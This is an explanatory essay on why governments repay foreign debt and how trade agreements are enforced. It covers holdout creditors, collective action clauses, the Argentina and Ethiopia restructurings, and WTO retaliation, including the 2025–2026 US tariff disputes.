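Investors in foreign-currency government bonds have made money over the long run, which they would not have done if governments had no reason to repay. In *Sovereign Bonds since Waterloo*, Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch (2019) collected monthly prices for 1,552 of these bonds traded in London and New York between 1815 and 2016, and the terms of more than 300 restructurings. After inflation and all losses from default, a portfolio of the bonds returned 6.9 percent a year on average, about 4 percentage points more than British or American government bonds. The average haircut, or creditors' loss in a restructuring, was 44 percent. Outright repudiation was rare and mostly followed wars, revolutions or the collapse of empires. Governments in default often kept paying some interest. Within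 five years of a default, creditors had on average recovered what their investment was worth the year before the crisis.

Some bonds did worse than the average. The worst-performing quarter still had substantial losses after six years, according to the NBER's *Explaining Why Investors Hold Sovereign Bonds with Default Risk*, and investors caught in Argentina's 2001 default did not break even until 2016. The sample also excludes the bank loans of the 1970s and 1980s, which account for most of the restructurings that Cruces and Trebesch studied.

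High returns help explain why lenders come back, as they did to Argentina in 2016, within months of the end of its seventh default, but they make repayment harder to explain. Suppose the 12-and-8 country pays 7 percent on its loans and can earn 3 percent on safe deposits. It would gain about 0.20 in every rich year by defaulting and saving, compared with 0.12 if it also paid 3 percent on its loans. Hellwig and Lorenzoni's explanation, in which interest rates are so low that countries can roll over their debt forever, also fits poorly, because few economies have grown by nearly 7 percent a year for long. It could still apply if most of the return is a payment for risk.

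### How much depends on sanctions

Bulow and Rogoff's claim is weakest if it means that governments repay because creditors themselves can punish them. Martinez and Sandleris looked for trade sanctions after recent defaults and found none, and some American states repaid creditors who had no power over them. Even where creditors did have power, it may not have supported much lending. *Gunboats, Reputation, and Sovereign Repayment* (Weidenmier 2004) studies the Confederacy, whose gun suppliers had stopped selling to it on credit until it paid its overdue bills. The Confederacy issued bonds in England largely to pay those bills, and it kept paying interest on the bonds until weeks before its capital fell. But the bonds covered less than 2 percent of its spending, and Weidenmier concludes that larger loans would require reputation or some other sanction to enforce repayment.

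The second theorem is less demanding because nobody has to intend the penalty. A collapse in bank lending at home limits debt in the same way as a blockade. On this reading, the theorem is consistent with the Argentine share prices, the fall in trade with all partners and the damage to domestic banks, partly because almost any loss from default counts as a penalty. The first theorem, that a good record of repayment supports no lending by itself, is the one that evidence could refute. The American states are the best evidence against it, but at most five of the nine paid everything. The higher interest rates that Cruces and Trebesch measured are far too small to explain repayment, and the longer exclusions matter less to a government that can save abroad. Reputation with lenders probably supports some debt, but the larger and better-identified losses are outside the credit market.

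## Holdout creditors and majority voting in debt restructuring

A settlement spares a defaulting country further damage to its trade and banks and lets its creditors recover some of their money, so most defaults end in a restructuring. The terms depend on how much harm creditors can do to the country and how long each side can wait. When there are thousands of creditors, the terms also depend on what happens to holdouts, the creditors who refuse the restructuring in the hope of full payment.

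### Bargaining with one creditor

*A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* describes a country that exports its output and whose banks can interfere with its shipments while it is in default. Interference would waste value that the two sides could share, so they settle at once. The country pays the banks to sign a court-enforceable contract to leave the current exports alone. It cannot bind itself to later payments, so the two sides bargain again over each later shipment.

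The banks' share of export revenue is the smallest of three amounts. It cannot exceed the share that sanctions would destroy, because the country would rather ship its goods and put up with the sanctions. It cannot exceed the country's gain from trading, because the country could consume the goods at home. Nor can it exceed what the banks would get in a bargain between two parties who both lose by waiting, which is

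(s + d) / (2s + d + r),

where d is the country's yearly discount rate, r is the interest rate that the banks could earn elsewhere, and s is the rate at which unsold goods spoil. The more impatient side gets less.

Suppose the country exports goods worth 10 a year, sanctions would destroy 10 percent of that revenue, and the goods would be worth 20 percent less at home. If d is 10 percent and r and s are both 5 percent, the bargaining share is 60 percent. The banks collect the smallest of the three shares (10, 20 and 60 percent), which is 1 a year, worth 20 at 5 percent interest. They collect the same amount whether the contract promises them 25 or 250. They could reduce a debt of 50 to 40 without giving up anything, which is why Bulow and Rogoff expected little from proposals in the 1980s to forgive 10 or 20 percent of the most troubled countries' debts.

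A high face value is more useful when exports fluctuate in ways that no court could verify. The two sides can set the debt high enough for the best years and negotiate it down in the others, instead of writing every contingency into the contract. Both sides then plan for partial default, as in Grossman and Van Huyck's model, although here the country pays because of sanctions.

Bargaining also explains why a rise in world interest rates can help a country that already owes more than it can be made to pay. If sanctions and the gains from trade are so large that the terms depend on each side's patience, a rise in r from 5 to 8 percent cuts the banks' share from 60 to about 54 percent, because the banks want to invest elsewhere. Almeida, Esquivel and colleagues (2026), in *Default and Interest Rate Shocks*, found that in 17 restructurings after defaults between 1999 and 2020, the haircut was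 6 to 7 points larger when the real American interest rate was one percentage point higher. The direction of this effect fits the model, but its size is uncertain because there are so few cases.

Bulow and Rogoff treat the lenders as one party. That was a reasonable simplification in the 1980s, when banks lent in groups under clauses that tied them together. During the 1990s, bonds replaced most of these loans, leaving each country's debt in the hands of many investors who had no such ties.

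### Why each creditor wants to hold out

Suppose a country owes $1 to each of 100 creditors and can pay $60 in total. If all of them accept a restructuring, each gets 60 cents. If 20 refuse and the country later pays them in full, the other 80 share the remaining $40 and get 50 cents each.

| Holdouts | Each holdout receives | Each of the others receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 60 cents |
| 1 | 100 cents | 59.6 cents |
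| 20 | 100 cents | 50 cents |
| 40 | 100 cents | 33.3 cents |

A single creditor who refuses gains 40 cents and costs each of the others less than half a cent. As more creditors refuse, accepting becomes less attractive, which leads still more to refuse. If enough refuse, the restructuring fails and the country remains in default, although all 100 creditors would have preferred 60 cents to a long delay.

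Now suppose that holders of 75 percent of the debt can accept the offer on behalf of everyone. A creditor who votes no gets the same 60 cents as the others if the offer passes, and keeps waiting for payment with them if it fails. Refusing no longer brings full payment, so each creditor can vote on whether the offer is a good one.

An investor can still block the vote by buying more than 25 percent of the debt. If defaulted claims trade at 30 cents on the dollar, buying 26 of the 100 costs 7.8. But if the debt is split into ten bonds of 10 each, and each bond votes separately, an investor can block the vote on one of them by buying 2.6 for 0.78. The cost of blocking a vote therefore depends on the size of the voting pool as well as the majority required.

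### How courts made holding out pay

The example assumes that holdouts eventually receive everything. A creditor who expects a 50 percent chance of full payment, and nothing otherwise, would do better to take the 60 cents. For a long time the odds were poor because judgments against governments were hard to collect. In *Sovereign Defaults in Court*, Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein collected 158 lawsuits that creditors filed in American and British courts against defaulting governments between 1976 and 2010. Fewer than one in ten debt crises led to such a lawsuit in the 1980s, but about half did by the 2000s. They also find that these disputes keep governments out of foreign capital markets, because creditors may try to seize the money raised by a new bond.

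The hedge fund Elliott Associates found a way to collect on a judgment against Peru without seizing the country's assets. In 2000 it persuaded a Brussels court to block Peru's payments to creditors who had accepted a restructuring. To avoid a new default, Peru paid Elliott about $58 million for debt that had cost the fund about $11 million.

Elliott's affiliate NML Capital used the same idea on a larger scale in *NML v. Argentina*. Argentina defaulted on about $80 billion of bonds in 2001. In exchanges in 2005 and 2010, holders of about 93 percent of those bonds accepted new ones worth around a third as much. NML refused and won judgments in New York, but could not collect. In 2012 it had an Argentine naval training ship detained in Ghana, but an international tribunal ordered the ship's release because warships are immune from seizure.

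The old bonds contained an equal-ranking (*pari passu*) clause, in which Argentina promised to rank its payment obligations on them at least equally with its other foreign debt. Judge Thomas Griesa held that Argentina had broken this promise by paying the new bonds, refusing to pay the old ones and passing a law against settling with the holdouts. His injunction barred Argentina from paying anything on the new bonds unless it also paid NML and the other plaintiffs everything it owed them, about $1.3 billion. The order also applied to the banks that passed payments on to bondholders. When Argentina sent $539 million to Bank of New York Mellon in June 2014, the bank did not forward it. Argentina was willing to pay the new bonds but defaulted on them a month later.

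Here courts enforce sovereign debt indirectly, by blocking payments to other creditors. No judge could take money from the Argentine treasury, but the injunction worked because the government wanted to pay its other creditors and could reach them only through banks that obeyed the court. The creditors who had accepted a loss were the first to go unpaid, and Argentine companies lost value each time a ruling made default more likely. The injunction would have put less pressure on a government that had already stopped paying everyone.

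Argentina also had a contractual reason not to settle at once. Until the end of 2014, holders of the new bonds could claim any better terms that it voluntarily offered the holdouts. A new president, Mauricio Macri, took office in December 2015, and in February 2016 his government agreed to pay the four largest holdouts about $4.65 billion, roughly three quarters of their claims. NML received about $2.3 billion for bonds with a principal of $617 million. Argentina then borrowed $16.5 billion to pay for the settlements, and the injunction ended. Later that year, Griesa ruled that paying some creditors and not others does not by itself break the equal-ranking clause, so the remedy may apply only to governments as defiant as Argentina was.

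### From separate votes to a single vote

Collective action clauses let a stated majority of bondholders change the payment terms for all holders. They had long been common in bonds governed by English law, but bonds governed by New York law usually required the consent of every holder whose payments would change. New York practice began to change in 2003, after Argentina's default, when Mexico issued a New York bond with a clause that set the majority at 75 percent. In August 2014, two months after the injunction against Argentina took effect, the International Capital Market Association published a model clause that lets a government pool all its bonds in a single vote.

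| Type of clause | Early use | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes | Mexico, 2003 | 75 percent of each bond |
| Pooled vote with a check on each bond | Uruguay, 2003 | 85 percent of all bonds together and two thirds of each |
| Same, with lower thresholds | Model clause of 2014 | Two thirds of all bonds together and half of each |
| Single vote | Model clause of 2014 | 75 percent of all bonds together |

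To use the single vote, the government must offer every holder the same terms or the same choice of terms. Otherwise it could win over the holders of large bonds by promising them money at the expense of those who hold small ones.

Greece used both pooled and separate voting when it restructured about €200 billion of debt in 2012. Most of the bonds were under Greek law and had no voting clauses, so the Greek parliament added one by statute. The statute pooled the votes and required a two-thirds majority of those cast. The vote passed and bound every holder of these bonds. Holders of the foreign-law bonds, which a Greek statute could not change, voted separately on each bond, and holdouts blocked the restructuring for about half of them. Greece paid the holdouts in full on about €6.4 billion of bonds, while the other investors lost more than half the value of their claims.

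The first large tests of the 2014 clauses came in August 2020, when Ecuador restructured $17.4 billion of bonds and Argentina about $65 billion. Both restructurings finished within months, and Argentina's exchange covered 99 percent of the eligible debt. But pooling had given governments a new way to manipulate a vote. Argentina at first wanted to count the votes before deciding which bonds to leave out of the pool, so that it could drop those whose holders had refused. It also wanted to be able to make the excluded holders another offer and count the bonds already exchanged towards the majority in the new vote. Investors objected, and the final agreement restricted both tactics.

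Old clauses remain in force until the bonds that contain them mature. Sri Lanka defaulted in 2022 on debt that included a $1 billion bond whose holders voted separately. Hamilton Reserve Bank, based in Saint Kitts and Nevis, claimed to hold more than a quarter of that bond and sued in New York for full payment. When Sri Lanka restructured $12.5 billion of bonds in December 2024, nearly all the other holders took part, but that bond stayed outside the exchange.

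### Does an easier restructuring weaken the reason to repay?

If countries can borrow because default would hurt them, a clause that makes default less painful could reduce lending. In the 12-and-8 example, permanent sanctions supported a debt of 2.1, but they would support only about 0.29 if the country could walk away from its debt after three years.

Under a majority voting clause, a minority of creditors can no longer prolong a default, but the majority can still refuse a bad offer for as long as it likes, so the country cannot simply abandon its debt. Voting lets many creditors bargain almost like the single lender in the constant recontracting model, who collects as much as its threats allow. The clause puts repayment at risk mainly if the disorder of a default is itself the deterrent, so that a government that could pay does so only because it fears years of lawsuits.

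Almeida and colleagues simulate a government that expects to renegotiate after a default, using figures for Mexico before 1982. Interest-rate rises on the scale of the early 1980s trigger a default 12 percent of the time if the haircut is fixed in advance, and 21 percent of the time if the two sides bargain over it. These results assume that a chance to renegotiate comes after more than five years on average. If the government expects one every two years, the figure with bargaining rises to 41 percent. The simulation contains no voting clauses, but anything that leads to earlier settlement could also make default more likely.

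If investors feared that voting clauses would tempt governments to default, they would demand higher interest on bonds that have them. Eichengreen and Mody compared bonds issued in the 1990s under English and New York law, and found that voting clauses were associated with lower interest rates for creditworthy borrowers and higher rates for weak ones. Becker, Richards and Thaicharoen found no extra cost for either group. Chung and Papaioannou studied the stronger clauses of 2014 and found lower borrowing costs for both. Carletti and colleagues studied euro-area bonds, where voting clauses became compulsory in 2013, and found lower yields on bonds with the clauses than on similar bonds without them. These studies measure the net effect on prices, so voting clauses may still tempt some governments to default. But investors seem to expect cheaper settlements to offset that risk, at least when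 the borrower is not already weak.

### Creditors who do not vote together

Bondholders and governments that have lent to the same country cannot bind each other by vote. In November 2020 the G20 and the Paris Club, an older group of mostly Western creditor governments, set up the Common Framework to coordinate debt relief for poor countries. It brought China and other newer lenders into the same committees as the Paris Club. A country that receives relief from its committee of government creditors must seek comparable terms from its other creditors, a rule known as comparability of treatment.

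The rule addresses the holdout problem on a larger scale. In *Relief for Ethiopian debt relief?*, Kessler and Vessereau (2026) point out that a small claim can give a creditor leverage, because once the large creditors have made a country's debt affordable, the country can repay a small creditor in full. Official creditors have the most to lose, because they want the country to recover for reasons besides the money. Bulow and Rogoff foresaw a related problem in the 1980s, showing that banks and debtors might be able to extract payments from taxpayers in creditor countries that valued trade with the debtor.

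Official creditors can respond by putting pressure on the debtor. In Zambia, their committee rejected the terms that the government had agreed with bondholders in November 2023, and the exchange went through only in June 2024, on revised terms. Ghana restructured $13 billion of bonds that October. Sri Lanka's income is too high to qualify for the Common Framework, but its official lenders demanded comparable treatment too. In April 2026, the Global Sovereign Debt Roundtable's *6th Cochairs Progress Report* described the restructurings of Zambia, Ghana, Sri Lanka and Suriname as largely complete apart from some commercial creditors.

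Ethiopia took longest to agree with its bondholders, although its only international bond, of $1 billion, made up just 3 percent of its foreign debt. It stopped paying in December 2023 under pressure from official creditors, who had suspended their own claims and did not want others to be paid in the meantime. Those creditors agreed on the outline of their relief in March 2025, based on IMF forecasts that soon proved far too low. With gold and coffee prices high, goods exports reached twice what the IMF had expected a year earlier. The bondholders argued that Ethiopia no longer needed debt reduction, but the comparability rule tied them to a settlement based on the old forecasts. According to Kessler and Vessereau, they also had to wait six months to learn the settlement's main terms.

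Three proposals followed in 2026. The last column of the table gives estimates from *Bondholders use threat of UK legal action to limit debt relief*, by the campaign group Debt Justice.

| Proposal | Cut in principal | Possible extra payment | Response | Bondholders' payment compared with governments' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 15 percent | Up to $180 million if exports beat forecasts | Official creditors rejected it | 28 percent more |
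| May | 12 percent | None | Bondholders rejected it | 4 percent more |
| June | 12 percent | Up to $90 million from a warrant | Both committees accepted it | 17 percent more if Ethiopia pays the full $90 million |

The warrant in the June deal gives its holder the right to buy a future Ethiopian bond that pays 4.5 percentage points more than US government bonds. If investors come to see Ethiopia as a safer borrower, the right becomes valuable, and Ethiopia can either issue the bond or buy the warrant back for no more than $90 million in total. Kessler and Vessereau prefer the warrant to payments linked to GDP or exports because it depends on a market judgment that neither side can easily manipulate, but they think 4.5 points is too generous.

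The bondholders' loss depends on how it is calculated. Kessler and Vessereau put it at about 10 percent in present value without the warrant, compared with 12.5 percent for official creditors. If Ethiopia pays the full $90 million, the bondholders lose about 3 percent. If unpaid interest stops being counted at an earlier date, their loss without the warrant is only about 2 percent. Official creditors also consider how long each lender postpones payment, and the bondholders gave up more by that measure.

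The official creditors accepted the deal in a letter of 31 July 2026, which Ethiopia's Ministry of Finance published in *Ethiopia announces favourable Comparability of Treatment assessment of Official Creditor Committee* (2026). They called the bondholders' contribution "relatively low" and warned that they would reduce the debt relief they were granting if the warrant turned out to give bondholders excessive benefits. This threat helps enforce the rule, because a government that overpays one group of creditors has to pay the other more too, and so has a reason to bargain hard.

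Ethiopia opened its Eurobond exchange on 25 November 2026. Approval by holders of 75 percent of the principal would bind all bondholders, who must submit their instructions by 11 December, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Targets Dec. 18 Settlement to End Nearly Three-Year Eurobond Default* (2026). The committee that negotiated the deal holds about 45 percent, so it needs support from other bondholders. Holders who stay out receive no warrant, according to The Rio Times' *Moody's May Upgrade Ethiopia After Bond Swap* (2026). Since the warrant could be worth up to 9 cents per dollar of old bonds, even a creditor who expects the vote to pass has a reason to take part.

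Faster communication might have shortened the dispute. The Global Sovereign Debt Roundtable's *Compendium of Common Understanding on Technical Issues* (2026) recommends that official and private creditors exchange information while the terms are being worked out, so that the debtor can negotiate with both at once. This would make it harder for either side to base its demands on outdated forecasts, although the conflict of interest would remain.

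### Changing the law instead of the contract

Bondholders twice threatened to sue Ethiopia in the English courts during its debt restructuring talks. Debt Justice believes the threats won them better terms. Kessler and Vessereau think the bondholders meant mainly to pressure official creditors. Lawmakers in New York and Britain have considered limiting such lawsuits by statute. A statute could also cover bonds that lack modern voting clauses.

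New York's law on champerty, the purchase of a claim in order to sue on it, once gave debtors a defence. A court accepted this defence against Elliott in its dispute with Peru in 1998, but an appeals court reversed the decision a year later, according to New York Focus' *Amid Global Debt Crisis, Albany Advances Bill to Rein In Hedge Funds* (2025). In 2004, after lobbying by Elliott and other funds, the legislature exempted purchases of claims above $500,000. A bill to remove the exemption for holdouts in sovereign debt passed the state Senate in June 2025 but never left committee in the Assembly, according to Octus' *NY State Assembly Adjourns Without Passing Sovereign Debt Champerty Bill*.

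Insurance Journal's *New York Lawmakers Revive Bill to Curb Distressed Sovereign Debt Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the 2026 version would also replace the fixed 9 percent interest that accrues before a judgment with a market rate. The change could matter a good deal to a patient holdout. At 9 percent simple interest, a claim of 100 grows to 190 in ten years, which would be worth about 117 today if money elsewhere earns 5 percent. At 5 percent simple interest, the claim would be worth only about 92 today. The Senate passed the bill on 2 June 2026, but its sponsors had no commitment from the Assembly's leaders to hold a vote, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and the legislature adjourned three days later.

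A more ambitious New York proposal, the Sovereign Debt Stability Act, would let a government petition for relief and put a plan to a vote of its creditors. Proskauer's *New York Legislature Proposes New Sovereign Debt Restructuring Bill* notes that the act could bind dissenting creditors, as corporate bankruptcy law does. The New York City Bar Association's *Sovereign Debt Stability Act Report* urged legislators to pause and study whether the act might harm the countries it was meant to help.

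Britain has had a narrower statute since 2010. Creditors suing in its courts over certain old debts of the poorest countries can recover no more than they would have received under an international relief programme. Campaigners want similar limits for newer debts. Kessler and Vessereau cite a report in which ODI, a London research institute, considers broad limits hard to apply and proposes an automatic pause in lawsuits while a government negotiates in good faith. Campos (2026) reports that Amundi, T. Rowe Price and other large bondholders proposed a contractual alternative in April 2026, under which emerging economies could suspend payments for up to a year in a crisis without defaulting.

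Lenders and borrowers can choose another jurisdiction's law for their next bond, which limits what any one legislature can achieve. In 2025 Texas barred issuers from using a buyer's intention to sue as a defence. According to the state's legislative analysis, the law "seeks to position Texas to be a leader in sovereign debt cases" (quoted in *Opposition to S.1477-A (Krueger) / A.643-B (González-Rojas) (Champerty Bill)* (2026), a letter from SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association). The industry's fight over New York's law suggests that lenders care a great deal about which courts have jurisdiction, as Bulow and Rogoff expected of creditors who rely on legal rights.

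## Retaliation as the enforcement of trade agreements

Bondholders can sue a defaulting government in New York or London. A government whose exports face an unlawful tariff can obtain a ruling from the World Trade Organization (WTO), but no court can make the other country lower the tariff. The exporting country's main remedy is to raise its own tariffs.

### Why large countries are tempted

A tariff is a tax on imports. If a country buys too little to affect world prices, foreign sellers keep charging the same price and its own buyers pay the whole tax. A large country's tariff reduces demand enough to push that price down, so foreign sellers bear part of the tax. Economists call the country's benefit from the lower price a terms-of-trade gain.

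Suppose country A imports 60 units of one good a year from country B at a price of 100, and B imports 60 units of another good from A at the same price. A then charges a tariff of 20 per unit. Buyers in A pay 110, sellers in B receive 90, and trade in that good falls to 40 units. A's government collects 800, of which 400 comes from A's own buyers and 400 from B's sellers. A also loses 100 on the 20 units it no longer imports, which were worth more to it than they cost, so its net gain is 300. B loses 400 on the units it still sells and 100 on those it no longer sells, or 500 in all.

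If demand is linear, A and B each do best with a tariff of 20, whatever the other does. The table shows each country's yearly gain or loss compared with free trade, with A's listed first.

| | B charges no tariff | B charges 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges no tariff | 0, 0 | −500, +300 |
| A charges 20 | +300, −500 | −200, −200 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. When both countries charge tariffs, what each gains at the expense of the other's sellers cancels out, and the lost trade leaves both worse off.

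For an agreed tariff, the basic condition for self-enforcement becomes

one-year gain from exceeding the agreed tariff ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × yearly loss from a tariff war.

For free trade, this means 300 ≤ 200δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.6. Less patient governments can still agree on a low tariff, because it leaves less to gain by cheating than free trade does. With a discount factor of 0.5, the lowest tariff they can sustain is 4. A government that cheats then gains 192 once and loses 192 in every later year, and those later losses are worth 192 today.

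### Import surges and safeguards

After the Second World War, rich countries cut their general tariffs steeply but kept imposing special restrictions on particular imports. Bagwell and Staiger's *A Theory of Managed Trade* (1990) explains both with one model. A tariff takes money from foreign sellers on every unit imported, so governments are more tempted to impose one when the volume of trade is higher.

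Suppose A and B have a δ of 0.7. A tariff war would cost each of them 467 in present value, so free trade is safe in a normal year. Then A's imports jump to 90 units for one year, and nobody expects a repeat. A could now gain 675 by charging its best tariff, 30, so it would break an agreement that required free trade. If the agreement lets A charge slightly more than 5 that year, A's gain from exceeding the permitted tariff drops below 467, and A complies. A still imports about 85 units, far more than usual. B's sellers lose some income, but much less than they would in a tariff war.

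In the example, governments tax only imports, a variant that Bagwell and Staiger (1988) discuss in the working-paper version. In their main model, exporting countries tax trade too, with the same result. They add that a surge calls for more protection if it is unusual for the industry. Where trade often swings widely, governments have more to lose from a breakdown and can tolerate larger surges. A trade deficit should bring higher tariffs if it widens because imports rise and lower tariffs if it widens because exports fall, so a deficit alone does not predict protection.

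WTO rules allow something close to the tariff of 5. Under a safeguard, a government may temporarily restrict imports if rising imports cause or threaten serious injury to a domestic industry. If imports have risen in absolute terms, the exporting countries may not retaliate for the first three years. Rosendorff and Milner explained such clauses as a response to political pressure that other governments cannot observe. Bagwell and Staiger's explanation does not require hidden information, because every government can see the surge in imports.

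Bown and Crowley (2013) first tested these predictions empirically and found that American import restrictions between 1997 and 2006 fit the model. New tariffs were more likely after rapid import growth and less likely in industries where imports usually fluctuated a lot. Rapid import growth also gives domestic firms a reason to lobby for protection, so the first finding alone would be weak evidence for the model. But tariffs were also more likely where the United States could expect a larger terms-of-trade gain, which lobbying does not obviously explain.

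### What the WTO adds to retaliation

In 1995 the WTO replaced the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947. Neither could force a member to do anything. Under the GATT, the losing government could block a ruling, and members authorized retaliation only once, by the Netherlands against the United States in 1952. WTO members adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, reject it.

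The loser then has a reasonable period to comply. If it doesn't, and the two sides cannot agree on compensation, the winner may ask to suspend trade concessions to the loser. The WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding calls this a last resort. Article 22 limits the suspension to a level equivalent to the harm, and arbitrators set the amount if the parties disagree.

A finding on who broke the rules matters because two governments in a trade dispute can each regard their own tariffs as retaliation. Other members also learn from the finding which government to trust. The limit on the amount of retaliation keeps a dispute over one product from growing into a general tariff war. That is a danger when governments misread one another, as firms do in Green and Porter's model of cartels.

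The procedure also delays the response. Cases often take several years, and retaliation covers only the harm done after the deadline for compliance. If B could reply to A's tariff only after three years, free trade would require a δ of about 0.84 instead of 0.6. A government that knows it will lose the case can therefore gain from a temporary breach.

### A price for breach or a sanction

Lawyers disagree about the purpose of retaliation. Some compare it to damages for breach of contract. In their view, a government may break a promise it finds too burdensome if it accepts an equivalent loss of trade. The European Union did roughly this in its dispute over hormone-treated beef, when it kept its import ban and, from 1999, accepted retaliation worth $116.8 million a year from the United States and a smaller amount from Canada.

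Other lawyers hold that a ruling obliges the loser to change its conduct, and that retaliation is a sanction meant to bring this about. Article 22 gives this view good support, because under it retaliation is temporary and is not preferred to full compliance. A government that suffers retaliation is still in breach, unlike one that has discharged its debt by paying damages. But a sanction designed to end a breach would normally exceed the harm, particularly when earlier losses go uncompensated, and Article 22 does not allow retaliation to do so.

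Tijmes, in *Jurisprudential developments on the purpose of WTO suspension of obligations*, finds that adjudicators treat inducing compliance as the general purpose of retaliation, but have mostly given priority to restoring the balance of concessions when they set its level. Spamann, in *The Myth of ‘Rebalancing’ Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice*, denies that retaliation restores that balance. The tariff game supports his view. When B answers A's tariff with an equal one, B's loss shrinks from 500 to 200 and A's gain of 300 turns into a loss of 200. Their losses are then equal, but both are worse off than under the agreement. Calling retaliation a price is misleading in one respect, since B receives no payment from A.

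### When the injured country is small

Even equal treatment depends on the injured country's size. Suppose country C buys only 6 units a year of A's good and imposes a tariff of 20. Because A can sell those units elsewhere at 100, buyers in C pay 120 and cut their imports to 2 units. C loses 40 and A loses nothing, so C has no reason to impose the tariff and the threat of it does not deter A.

Small countries have therefore asked to suspend obligations other than tariff commitments, especially the protection of foreign patents and copyrights. Copying a film or a medicine hurts its foreign owner without raising prices at home.

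| Complaint | Retaliation allowed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ecuador against the EU's banana import rules | $201.6 million a year (2000), after Ecuador asked for $450 million | Ecuador never retaliated |
| Antigua and Barbuda against American limits on online gambling | $21 million a year (2007), after Antigua asked for $3.44 billion | Antigua got formal permission in 2013, but years later it had neither retaliated nor reached a settlement |
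| Brazil against American cotton subsidies | A formula (2009) that gave about $830 million for 2010 | The United States paid Brazil not to retaliate |

Ecuador was the world's largest banana exporter but a tiny market for European goods. Tariffs on European machinery or raw materials would mainly have raised costs for its own firms, so the arbitrators let it suspend copyright and some other intellectual property rights instead. The European Union eventually changed its rules, but the United States had also retaliated, with tariffs on $191.4 million of European goods a year, so the change is weak evidence of Ecuador's leverage. Antigua also had permission to suspend intellectual property rights. A small country that does this may frighten off investors or lose favors from a powerful partner, which may hurt it more than the original breach did.

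Brazil was large enough for the United States to take its threat of retaliation seriously. In 2010 it published a list of American goods for higher tariffs and prepared to suspend intellectual property rights. Just before the tariffs were due to start, the United States offered $147.3 million a year for a fund to help Brazilian cotton growers. The payments stopped in 2013, and a final payment of $300 million settled the case in 2014. The threat made the United States pay for its breach, but it did not end the subsidies during those four years.

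The European Union had more success against the American steel tariffs of 2002, which went as high as 30 percent. The Bush administration called them safeguards, but the WTO ruled that they did not meet the conditions for safeguards. The EU threatened tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, choosing products from politically contested states, and Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003. By then they had protected American producers for more than a year and a half, and WTO rules required no compensation for that period.

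### Appeals that nobody can hear

The WTO's Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case. Republican and Democratic administrations complained that it had exceeded its powers, and the United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few members remained. A losing government can still appeal, but because nobody can hear the appeal, WTO members cannot adopt the ruling and the winner gets no permission to retaliate. In 2020, for example, a panel found that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules, and the United States appealed.

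The European Union, China, Brazil, Canada and others set up an interim arrangement in 2020, under which arbitrators hear appeals in disputes between the participants. Japan joined later, but the United States has stayed out. In 2021 the EU also gave itself the power to retaliate when an opponent blocks a case by appealing. A government that retaliates in this way is again judging for itself whether the other side has complied, as in Telser's account of self-enforcing agreements.

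### The American tariffs of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 President Trump raised tariffs on nearly every trading partner under the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The "reciprocal" rates he announced in April came from a formula based on each country's trade surplus with the United States. The tariffs broke American commitments at the WTO, but partners could expect little from winning a case there.

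China retaliated at once, and within days American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145 percent and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125 percent. China also restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In May the two governments agreed to cut the new American tariffs to 30 percent and the Chinese ones to 10 percent. The European Union prepared tariffs on €93 billion of American goods but suspended them, and in July it accepted a 15 percent tariff on most of its exports. Japan accepted a similar rate. Canada had retaliated early but withdrew most of its counter-tariffs in September 2025, as Mondaq's *From Duties To Import Bans* recounts.

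In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs by six votes to three, ending tariffs that no foreign government had managed to end (Popli (2026), *Supreme Court Rules Most of Trump's Tariffs Are Illegal*). By early October the government had refunded about $126 billion, including interest, of the roughly $166 billion it had collected, according to Mondaq's *Relief In Sight*. The refunds went to American importers. The court ruled on whether Congress had given the president the power to impose the tariffs, not on whether the United States had broken its promises to other countries.

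The administration also kept finding other laws to use. Reason's *Trump keeps coming up with legally dubious tariff justifications* (2026) reports that Trump announced new worldwide tariffs within hours of the Supreme Court's decision, under a provision for balance-of-payments problems. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump’s latest 10% tariffs found unlawful by U.S. trade court* (2026) explains that the Court of International Trade found this 10 percent tariff unlawful in May but blocked it only for two companies and Washington state. An appeals court let collection continue, and the tariff expired in July when it reached its 150-day legal limit. The administration then imposed tariffs on 60 economies for failing to ban goods made with forced labor. Importers and states challenged those too. The court had heard the case but not ruled by mid-October, according to Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation*.

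Canada retaliated against American tariffs again in 2026. In July the United States declined to extend the North American trade agreement for another 16 years, which left it in force but subject to yearly reviews. On 22 August it began charging a 50 percent tariff, under a 1930 law, on about $20 billion of Canadian goods, or about 5 percent of Canada's exports to the United States by PBS News' count. On 8 September Canada imposed tariffs of 15 to 50 percent on American goods of the same value. The United States responded that day by banning imports of certain Canadian alcohol, dairy products and motorcycles, and by moving to exclude Canadian goods from a federal purchasing program.

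Each government says it is responding to the other. The American proclamations cite Canadian provinces' bans on American alcohol, which date from the tariff dispute of early 2025. Each also says the other changed its terms just before talks collapsed in August. With a neutral finding, other countries could at least have known whom to believe.

In early December, Canada and the United States were talking again. *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks* (Percival, 2026) reports that Canadian officials hoped for a preliminary deal around the G20 summit in mid-December. Trump had threatened to double tariffs on Canadian cars to 50 percent on 1 January but had not yet signed an order. Canada's chief negotiator, Janice Charette, acknowledged that a tariff-free agreement may be out of reach, according to *Trade negotiator says interim deal possible after U.S. midterms sent clear message*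 (CityNews, 2026).

### How well the repeated game fits

The theory predicts some of this pattern. China could impose large costs on the United States, and the two soon cut their tariffs together. Partners that could do less damage, or would not risk retaliating, ended up facing higher American tariffs without imposing matching ones. Older evidence also suggests that governments respond to the temptation in the model. Christian Broda, Nuno Limão and David Weinstein found that countries outside the WTO set higher tariffs on goods where they had more power over the price.

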